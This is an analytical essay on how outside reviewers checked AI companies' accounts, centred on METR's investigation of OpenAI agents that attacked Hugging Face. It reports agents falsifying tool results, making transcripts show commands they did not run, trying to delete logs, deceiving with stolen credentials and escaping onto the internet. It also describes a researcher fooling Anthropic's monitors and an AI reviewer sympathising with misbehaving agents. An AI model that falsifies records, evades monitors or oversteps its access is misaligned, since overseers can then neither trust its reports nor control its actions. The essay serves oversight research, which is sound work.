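At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained a tool result that the agent had falsified. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" and no pause because the command never ran. By 11 July, the agents could also make a transcript show one command while they ran a different one.

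Every falsification the researchers found was a small test of this kind and easy to notice. They found no agent that used the technique to fake a successful break-in. But a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down. Many had not yet submitted an answer. The tests may have been an end in themselves, or preparation for something that the shutdown prevented.

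The figure of 96 is a minimum, because the search that produced it missed at least one known case, in the transcript of the agent that had started the message board. Wijk and colleagues also could not rule out subtler falsifications, since a good one would look like an ordinary result. They doubt that there were many, because they would expect to see some attempts between an obvious test and a perfect forgery, and they saw none. I also expect that a much better technique would have left messages on the board, because the agents shared their advances there and nearly a hundred others copied them. But the researchers did not search thoroughly for such messages.

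Wijk and colleagues also considered whether agents had deleted earlier parts of their transcripts. Many poisoned agents wanted to, and some edited log files, although they realised that a grader would probably not use those files. OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately, and the researchers found no successful edits up to 13 July. Over the next six days, however, agents got further into OpenAI's systems, which could have given them new ways to alter records. The researchers could not rule out that some had done so.

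The agents' technique left evidence in the transcript, because an agent had to prepare the falsification first. An AI grader that reads the transcript from the start might notice this preparation. A grader that reads only the last few pages, where the flag appears, would miss it and have little basis for checking whether the flag was obtained legitimately.

### What OpenAI decided

OpenAI also shaped the evidence in a more ordinary way, by setting the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the transcripts that the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI said it chose the start and end dates because an agent first gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts support the 13 July date, but checking the 26 June date was outside the agreed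 scope.

Important events fell outside these dates. Agents exchanged notes on an unauthorised forum throughout May and June and eventually found a way onto the internet, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, write that an OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May. The later intrusion into OpenAI's systems was also out of scope. OpenAI covered the events before and after the period in its own 37-page report, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

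The agreement also limited the investigation to seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions they had received and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Six of these were close to questions METR had proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. It had, because the impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. But the agreement left out three other topics from METR's proposal: how training produces such behaviour, whether an incident is part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

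According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI publicly said that software for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in, but that this software was not running during the tests. The outside researchers had no mandate to test that claim, so readers of their report have only OpenAI's statement to rely on.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues included more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in a private version. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, and the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used, and of how often the agents' computing environments reset.

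The researchers partly made up for this by marking what was missing. Where OpenAI made a cut, the two sides looked for wording to describe it, and the researchers state on the first page that OpenAI made no other cuts that mattered to the conclusions. This helps readers, who cannot see the missing passages but know they exist and have the researchers' word, not just OpenAI's, on whether they were important.

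### How the evidence changed in three visits

Wijk and colleagues had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but they went three times, for six days in total, because they kept asking whether they had seen enough of the data.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message board entries | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | First draft, with no firm conclusions |
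| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | The researchers found that most of the attack was missing from the transcripts |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | They had a nearly complete set and discovered the falsified results |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. After the first visit, the researchers proposed a much broader collection. They were also willing to continue with the transcripts they had if they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI chose that option because assembling the broader collection would have taken much more time.

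On the second visit, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers found the writers of only three of these. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found six. Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, but OpenAI then repeated the search with about 300 messages clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

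OpenAI therefore invited the researchers back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it selected transcripts by searching for any from ExploitGym, dated 7 to 13 July, that mentioned the main message board. This rule was better because it did not depend on anyone's idea of what an attack looks like. It also included transcripts from agents that had only worked on cheating or had only read the board.

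With transcripts from nearly every agent that wrote messages, the researchers could trace a message from its writer to the agents that acted on it. They worked out who had organised the large projects and found that a term they had taken for a phase of the work was an agent's name. They also learned that some tool results were false, which their earlier search for deception had missed. If they had published after the second visit, they would have relied on transcripts that agents had falsified, without reporting the falsification.

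I don't see evidence that OpenAI chose the first set to mislead. The company confirmed the researchers' finding with a larger sample than theirs, then supplied data that made the incident look more serious. Still, a reviewer who received only the first 285 transcripts would have had no obvious reason to think that about 1,000 more were missing.

### Checking the transcripts against the message board

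On the third visit, Wijk and colleagues repeated the tracing exercise to estimate how complete the new set was:

1. They started with everything that agents had posted on the board between 7 and 13 July and excluded pieces of files. Agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries, which made up about 87% of the 1.2 million, so a random sample of all entries would have contained little else.
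2. They drew 100 of the remaining messages at random.
3. For each one, they had an AI agent search every transcript for the exact action that posted the message. If it found nothing, it had to try again by other means.
4. They sorted the results. The agent found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six it found the agent that had probably written the message, or the script behind it, but not the action itself. It could not trace the last one at all.

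In most of the six cases, the transcript ended too early or lost a section when the agent's computing environment reset. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it had found messages from itself that it did not remember sending.

The researchers concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The first figure is slightly optimistic, because one untraced message in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true gap of up to about 5%. For the second figure, 93 out of 100 implies a range of roughly 86% to 97%. However, missed matches make a set look less complete than it is, and OpenAI's recount of the 15 messages had shown that such misses were common.

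This check was possible only because there were two records of the same events. A set of transcripts doesn't show how many others exist, but the board contained messages from every agent that had posted there, whether or not OpenAI had handed over that agent's transcript. Each message that couldn't be traced to a transcript was therefore a sign that one was missing. The sampling also has to start from the board. Wijk and colleagues built another database by starting from the transcripts and looking for the messages they mentioned, and they note that it could not have revealed a missing transcript.

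The check does not cover agents that communicated only in other places, as some did, including through Hugging Face's own datasets. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that went through the package store. The researchers thought this was consistent with what they had seen but did not investigate it carefully. The check also does not cover the period before 7 July, because OpenAI wiped the store on 6 July.

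A successful match shows that the agent posted a certain message, but not that the rest of the transcript is true. The transcript may still contain a false tool result elsewhere, as 96 of the transcripts did.

The other weakness is that both records came from OpenAI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, as with Peregrine's ledgers and bank statements. A company could pass this check by removing both a transcript and that agent's messages from the board. This would be difficult, since other agents quoted and answered those messages in their own transcripts, and nothing suggests that OpenAI tried. Tampering by the agents is a more realistic worry. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, by which time agents had administrator access to the system that held it. The researchers saw agents try to edit or delete messages and saw none succeed, but they had no transcripts from the last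 days before the copy. A tamper-evident log, which makes any later change detectable, would have shown whether the board was altered in those days.

Hugging Face had the only detailed record that did not come from OpenAI. It published a technical timeline that Willison (2026) called "extremely detailed", and Wijk and colleagues relied on it for some of the technical facts of the attack. Like a bank's reply to an auditor, the timeline is outside evidence, because Hugging Face was the agents' target and had no reason to protect them. But Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its servers, not what they had written to each other or why.

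The researchers found another partial check within the transcripts. OpenAI had not supplied the times of individual actions, so they reconstructed them from moments when an agent saw a clock time, such as in a website's reply. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 of these known times and estimated each from its neighbours. The typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was off by about nine hours. They then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, which closely matched their estimates. An agent inventing a sequence of events would have had to keep all such incidental details consistent.

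### An AI reader that had taken part

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. The researchers had six days at OpenAI, but a person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to get through 1,300 transcripts of even one million tokens each.

The researchers used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. For each of 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with transcripts, Sol went through every section of every transcript, listed relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers also read selected parts of many transcripts themselves and spot-checked what they could.

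The AI review used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. In *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported the researchers' warning that relying on AI in this way could weaken the investigation. OpenAI had supplied the evidence, the AI model that read it and the credit to run that model. Copies of the same model had also taken part in the attack.

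Sol made plain mistakes. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. When the researchers asked an agent to search freely for anything interesting, many of its claims proved unfounded when checked. The researchers believe that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

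More subtly, Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and labelled it a harmless diagnostic. Sol's account did not make clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. The researchers asked a second Sol agent to review the episode. It replied that the first Sol agent might have made the behaviour sound *too* worrying, because other agents on the board had approved the change and, as far as the attacker knew, the code's owner might have approved it too.

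Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that either agent was lying. But they worried that the examples Sol chose and the summaries it wrote were too charitable about the agents' deception, or made their teamwork sound more impressive than it was.

This resembles the slanted wording in company filings and scientific papers, except that nobody appears to have written the transcripts to persuade a human or AI investigator. A transcript is a very long first-person account in which an agent explains why each step makes sense. An AI reviewer that reads a million tokens of this and little else may come to share the agent's assumptions. Part of the reason may be that models judge the source of a passage by how it sounds, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found, and an agent's reasoning sounds much like the reviewer's own. This could be especially true when the agent and the reviewer are the same model or closely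 related models. A simple test would be to have another company's model read the same transcripts.

A second opinion from the same model was of little use here because it had the same bias as the first reader's and moved the conclusion further in the wrong direction.

The researchers also could not rule out deliberate deception. Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more inclined to protect those agents. The researchers noticed no case in which Sol lied about what it had read, but they were not confident they would have caught one.

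How much this matters depends on the finding. If Sol flags a falsified tool result, a person can check it in the transcript, but if Sol finds nothing, there is no specific passage to check. Several of the more reassuring conclusions rest on Sol finding little or nothing, including that agents seldom reasoned about deceiving people and that none falsified a result in a subtle way. Sol's less reassuring conclusion that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and that none did, depends on the same kind of search. OpenAI's staff had a similar impression about deception, and their monitoring had found nothing notable at that point, but they are not an independent check on OpenAI's model.

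Investigators could measure this weakness by planting falsifications in copies of some transcripts and counting how many the AI reader finds. Wijk and colleagues got one such test by accident when they noticed that Sol had missed the false result in the transcript of the board's founder.

The researchers say that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, and AI searches found most of the false results. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) treated the investigation as a real-world test of the idea that people can use AI to counter rogue AI and concluded that it "came up short", which is too harsh. The investigation does show that a model's summary of another model's conduct needs checking against the transcript, particularly when the summary is mild.

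### Was the investigation independent?

In July, under pressure to explain what had happened, OpenAI promised "a thorough review along with external advisors" (Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder, METR was already arguing that companies should keep systematic records of such incidents and allow deeper investigation of the most serious ones, ideally by independent researchers.

Wijk and colleagues think the exercise set an "excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in while its own investigation was still under way. It gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute, and let them question nine of its researchers in some depth. METR took no payment apart from the free credit. The outside report also gave the public information that OpenAI's own report did not. Mowshowitz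 (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, points out that OpenAI's account has essentially no direct quotations from the models' reasoning, whereas the outside report has many.

Critics reply that an investigation is not independent if its subject chooses the dates, the questions and the data, and can then cut the text. Jackson and Ford called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model behind about 95% of the attack, so the researchers could not run experiments on it. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. OpenAI is not obliged to invite METR back after the next incident.

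Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from giving outsiders access, and that this influenced some of their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating the redactions. They stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this influence, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been more critical.

The critics are right about the scope and the text, and I think METR is right about the value. Outsiders reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI selected the questions and records, so calling the investigation "independent" overstates it. Like KPMG's report on Wirecard, the outsiders' report is useful mainly because it states precisely what the investigators could not verify.

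METR could ask for more data but could not demand it. California's rules did not even require OpenAI to report the incident, according to KQED. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI have called for a federal agency that would investigate AI companies, Common Dreams reported. An agency with the legal power to seize records could choose its own dates and copy the message board before anyone could alter it, but it would still need an AI model to read the transcripts.

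## Company documents and statements in reviews of AI developers

The researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face could compare the agents' transcripts with a message board. Most outside reviewers of AI developers have no second record to check against. They usually judge a company's own account of how dangerous its models are, using documents the company wrote, answers from its staff and whatever access to the models it allows.

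For a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, METR received existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The existing materials are the hardest to slant because they were written for other readers, but the company still chooses which ones to share. The written answers are easier to slant because staff write them for the reviewer. In an interview, the reviewer can follow up on a vague reply immediately, but still has only the employee's word for what they say.

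### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, about the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR examined whether these agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

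METR had access to the most capable internal models at all four companies, and to some non-public information, such as how the companies used agents in their own work. It could test some parts of its argument much better than others:

| Question | Evidence | What METR could test itself |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agents do? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks, company information on internal use | Most of it |
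| Do they misbehave? | Public reports, incidents that companies reported privately, cheating in METR's own tests | Only its own tests |
| Do they need written reasoning for hard tasks? | Information on the models' design, four benchmarks taken without reasoning | A good deal |
| Did companies train that reasoning to look legible? | Company statements that they had not done so intentionally | METR lists no direct test |
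| Does monitoring work? | Company descriptions, and a METR researcher's test inside Anthropic | Anthropic's monitors |

METR's conclusion that people can probably monitor agents by reading their reasoning depends on the third and fourth rows. If a model can't do hard tasks without writing out its reasoning, a monitor has something to read. METR could check this by removing the reasoning and measuring how much worse the model did. But if a company rewarded a model for reasoning that looked clear, the model might learn to write clear-looking reasoning that left things out. On that point, METR relied on the companies' statements and its own experiments on how misleading reasoning can be. The statements covered only intentional training, so all four could have been true even if a model's reasoning had become misleading by accident.

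The privately reported incidents are useful because outsiders would otherwise never have heard of them. But a company can report only the incidents it noticed, and it need not report all of those. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power. Missing reports threaten this second finding more than the first, because a single unreported case could overturn it.

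The strongest evidence on monitoring came from a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and tried to get past its monitors while posing as a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort. However, the monitors would have discovered the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors because they have to plan in writing. A written description of the monitors would probably not have revealed the weakness or why it mattered less than it seemed. METR's summary mentions no such test at the other three companies.

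*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a post by an advocacy group that wants Congress to require such assessments, says the companies had no right to approve the final report. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and let it use their models for free. A company that disliked a report could still decline to take part next time.

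METR also warned that more robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible in the coming months. By July, according to METR's August investigation, OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face. The assessment, which covered models from February and March, was out of date within half a year.

### A survey of sixteen employees

A smaller METR review, also from May 2026, shows what a reviewer can find by questioning a company's evidence closely. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). Most of Anthropic's tests of how well the model could work alone had become too easy for it, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements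 to the software around it.

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, but five had at first chosen something other than the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says in an appendix that correspondence revealed one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's more accurate wording was that one person had not answered and the other 15 put the chance below 50%.

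The lowest answer available was "below 50%", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. Even a unanimous result therefore could not show that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

Anthropic also followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk. This could correct answers that overstated the risk, but not any among the other 11 that understated it because someone had misread the question. The effect is similar to that of publishing only the best of many benchmark scores, and it does not require bad faith. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

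The survey's wording was biased in the same direction. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Staff also read at the start that their answers were a main input in deciding whether the model belonged in a higher risk category. METR treated these as minor problems, and they probably were, but an outsider who read only the published result would not have known about them.

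METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence from outside the report. This included its own tests of the model and months of public use with no credible account of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Its tests provided independent evidence, as a bank's confirmation does in an audit, but they could show only what the model managed in those tests, not what it was doing inside Anthropic.

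Anthropic shared the survey questions, answered METR's queries and was expected to correct the misleading sentence. METR therefore dropped the criticism from the updated version of its review, which rates the adequacy of Anthropic's information as "sufficient". That rating is fair to the corrected report, but readers who miss the footnote and appendix mentioning the correction will not learn that the original contained a misleading sentence, which is relevant to how far they should trust the next report.

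An AI reviewer could have found part of this by comparing the document with another public one, in which Anthropic had mentioned the five initial answers. Neither document mentioned the person who never answered. METR learned of that case because it could question Anthropic and had time to follow up on the replies. A model that only reads a fixed folder and returns a score can't question the company or follow up on its replies.

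### Closer access and heavier redactions

From August to October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR also saw internal figures on benchmark results, computing power and staff numbers. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

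METR read the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

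In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but it is also true of 1.2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. This is a mild example of slanted wording that an outsider could not have recognised without seeing the private figure.

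METR's own estimate also warrants caution. It uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

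The public can check even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's judgement on the main conclusion instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement if METR is competent and independent.

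Two reviews by the same organisation can rest on very different evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assesses another part of the same August report. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of it, and Anthropic could veto publication. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. The reviewers disclose these limits in the first lines, but a headline saying that METR had reviewed Anthropic's report would fit either review.

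### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale that would make such differences visible. Each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describes how much confidence an audit can support:

| Level | Access and evidence | What stays on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit, mainly of a particular system, that leans heavily on company information | Much of what the company supplies | Best current practice |
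| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and a broader look at risks across the company | Fewer of the company's statements | Near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | The relevant systems, processes and risks across the company, with fewer assumptions | That the company has not mounted a serious, well-hidden deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verification meant to survive deception by the company | Nothing that could conceal a significant deception | Not yet feasible |

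Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. Depending on the level, auditors might examine a model's internals, records of its training, the allocation of computing power and the minutes of safety decisions, and might interview staff. No audit has reached AAL-4 because the methods it needs do not yet exist, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and early trials to develop them.

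The access METR had during its 11 weeks at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1. But METR was studying one question about the company, whereas an AAL-2 audit would cover its risks more broadly. The level alone can hide that difference, so an auditor would still have to publish the audit's scope as well.

The scale's most useful feature is that it accounts for possible deception by the company. Even careful auditors at the lower levels can reach a false conclusion if the company lies consistently, as KPMG's investigators found with Wirecard's transaction records. Readers can tell from an AAL-1 rating that the audit was not designed to catch this.

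Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company selected. That would have helped with the survey of 16 employees, where Anthropic wrote the question, the possible answers and the follow-up. They also propose standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and want findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Several of the authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which carry out such assessments and would have more work under the proposal. Still, their diagnosis is consistent with METR's reviews, which also show that companies will sometimes grant the access the proposal calls for.

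### The auditors promised for December

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month. The statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, followed a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force. The six had signed a voluntary accord in September with the same general promises but no dates.

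*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the new deadlines. By 31 December, each company is also to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for completing any work.

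The announced commitments do not specify what the auditors may see, whether they may publish their findings, or who decides whether they are qualified. The standards are internal, which suggests that each company will write its own, and they are due a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor. An auditor could end up certifying that a company follows rules the company chose. A SOC 2 auditor also tests a list of controls supplied by the client, but professional standards govern how the auditor tests them and what the report must contain.

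Anthropic has published more about its plans than the accord requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company describes giving a METR team "employee-like access" and working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models and to hold no equity in the company they assess. By Anthropic's account, the September accord referred to auditors *or evaluators*. The December statement mentions only an auditor, and it is not clear whether arrangements like these will count.

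Auditors may also have little to audit yet. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, argues that talk of auditing is premature. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly verify or falsify. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

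An accountant can confirm a balance with the bank, but no outside body knows the true probability that a model will misbehave. An auditor can still check many of the facts that a risk estimate depends on, such as whether monitoring software was running on a given date or how many employees answered a survey. Requiring a company to state such facts in a standard form would give its auditor specific claims to test and leave less room for phrases like "not yet by a factor of 2".

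Brundage and colleagues also propose a body, modelled on the PCAOB, that would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Without such a body, a company could satisfy the December pledge by hiring a firm that asks few questions. DeepDelver's allegations about SOC 2 reports suggest that a customer might find this hard to notice.

### When silence counts as bad news

An auditor who cannot demand documents may still learn something from a company's refusal to share them. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a model in which a seller knows the quality of its product and can either prove it to buyers or stay silent, but cannot forge the proof. If buyers are sceptical enough, the seller discloses almost everything, because silence would make it look worse than the truth would.

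Suppose 100 AI developers take the same safety test, scored from 1 (worst) to 5, and 20 developers get each score. Nobody can alter a score, but each developer decides whether to publish its own. A hospital choosing among them assigns every developer that doesn't publish the average score of that group.

1. If nobody publishes, the hospital rates everyone at 3. The 40 developers with a 4 or a 5 do better by publishing.
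2. The 60 that remain silent have an average of 2, so the developers with a 3 now publish.
3. The average among the last 40 is 1.5, so the developers with a 2 publish as well.
4. Only the developers with a 1 are left, and their silence gives them away.

The hospital didn't have to demand any documents, but it did need to know that every developer had a score. Suppose 20 of the 100 had never taken the test, leaving 80 developers, with 16 at each score. Suppose also that those 20 would have averaged 3, and that the hospital can't tell them from developers that are hiding a result. If everyone with a 1 or a 2 stays silent, the silent group has 52 members and an average of about 2.08. A developer with a 2 now does slightly better by staying silent, while one with a 3 still publishes. So 32 developers can hide bad results, and the 20 untested developers get a worse rating than they deserve.

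A less sceptical hospital would do worse. If it treated silence as uninformative and gave every silent developer a 3, developers who scored 1 would gain two points by hiding their results.

An AI reviewer that scores only the documents in front of it can miss evidence that the company has withheld. Its training data may show that companies normally keep incident reports, but not that this company wrote fourteen of them last year or ran a safety test in March. The person who sets up the review can supply some of that information as a list of what should exist, such as every test the company has run and every serial number in its incident log. The list has to come from a source other than the company, or the reviewer needs a way to check it. METR could discover a missing answer in Anthropic's survey because it knew the question and the number of participants, which was 16.

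The reviewer also needs a rule for handling gaps in the evidence. A company asked for a missing test result might reply with a thoughtful page on its approach to testing. *Who Audits the Auditors?* suggests a strict protocol for AI auditors, under which an auditor might change its verdict in response to new evidence but not to a new description of the same situation. That rule would have helped the AI reviewers that gave scientific papers credit for merely discussing a limitation.

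Real reviews of AI developers break several other assumptions of the model. The model assumes that publishing evidence does not harm the company, but Anthropic had a plausible reason to redact evidence that might help its competitors. Once some companies have good reasons for keeping quiet, others can hide behind the same reasons, much as the 32 developers hid behind the 20. METR's right to see the redacted evidence and report whether it mattered helps to distinguish companies with good reasons from those hiding behind them.

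Readers also need to know which way the company wants to sway them. This is obvious for a safety score but less clear for the speed of Anthropic's research, since a high figure might impress investors but alarm regulators. A sceptical reader who doesn't know which audience the company had in mind can't tell whether a vague number is likely to be too high or too low.

Finally, the evidence has to be hard to forge. A model's score in a test that METR runs itself comes fairly close to meeting this requirement, but a company can easily generate a page of text. If reviewers count silence against a company and documents are easy to invent, the pressure to disclose also encourages the company to fabricate evidence.

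### More frequent audits and better concealment

Brundage and colleagues want continuous monitoring to supplement occasional audits, because AI systems change within days. More frequent checks should deter some violations, but they could also give a company more reason to conceal the rest, unless there are records it cannot alter.

Suppose a company that breaks a safety rule pays a penalty of 100 if an auditor finds out. Audits catch every violation left in the open but only 20% of hidden ones. Hiding a violation costs the company 10.

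- **Audits with a 10% chance.** A violation in the open costs the company 10 on average, and a hidden one costs 12 (10 for the hiding plus an expected penalty of 2). The company commits any violation worth more than 10 to it and doesn't bother to hide it. Auditors catch 10% of violations.
- **Audits with a 50% chance.** A violation in the open now costs 50 and a hidden one only 20. The company gives up violations worth between 10 and 20, but hides all the rest. Auditors again catch 10%, because half of the violations face an audit and a fifth of those come to light.

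Increasing audits fivefold has prevented some violations. But the auditors don't catch a larger share of the violations that remain, which are the ones that benefit the company most. Someone who judged the programme by the number of violations found would see that number fall and might think the problem was nearly solved.

Now suppose the company can't erase its systems' records, so an audit catches a hidden violation 90% of the time. With a 50% chance of an audit, hiding a violation costs the company 55 on average, while leaving it in the open costs 50. The company stops hiding violations and commits only those worth more than 50 to it, and the auditors catch half of them. In this example, preventing the company from erasing records had a much larger effect than increasing the number of audits.

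The example assumes that the company coldly calculates its own interest and knows how the audits work. AI agents may fit this description better than most companies do. OpenAI's agents falsified tool results because they expected a grader, which did not exist. More monitoring of agents like these could produce more falsified transcripts unless something outside the agents' reach also keeps a record.

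Records can disappear without anyone intending to hide a violation. Whatever the reason for it, OpenAI's wipe of its package store prevented outside researchers from using their main check on earlier events. The announced December commitments set a date for hiring auditors but don't say how long companies must keep the records those auditors will need. An auditor hired on 31 December could ask for a set retention period on the first day, before negotiating any other access.

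## Proposals for AI auditors in sealed hardware

Several researchers have proposed letting an AI auditor read material that companies won't publish, such as the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of its research. The auditor would be a language model running in sealed hardware. It would release a few short answers to an outsider's questions and keep nothing afterwards.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov et al., 2025) argues that a capable model can act as a trusted third party if it has no memory between jobs and strict controls limit its inputs and outputs. Cryptography could in principle fill this role without requiring trust in any hardware, but running a language model that way takes hundreds of seconds per token, according to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026).

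Sealed hardware stops the machine's operator from reading the data, but the model can still reveal it in its answers. Duddu and He found this in a working system that ran small models on an Intel processor and an Nvidia chip, both in sealed mode. They added a second model that checks every answer and rewrites any that reveal private information. A simpler remedy is to allow only very short answers.

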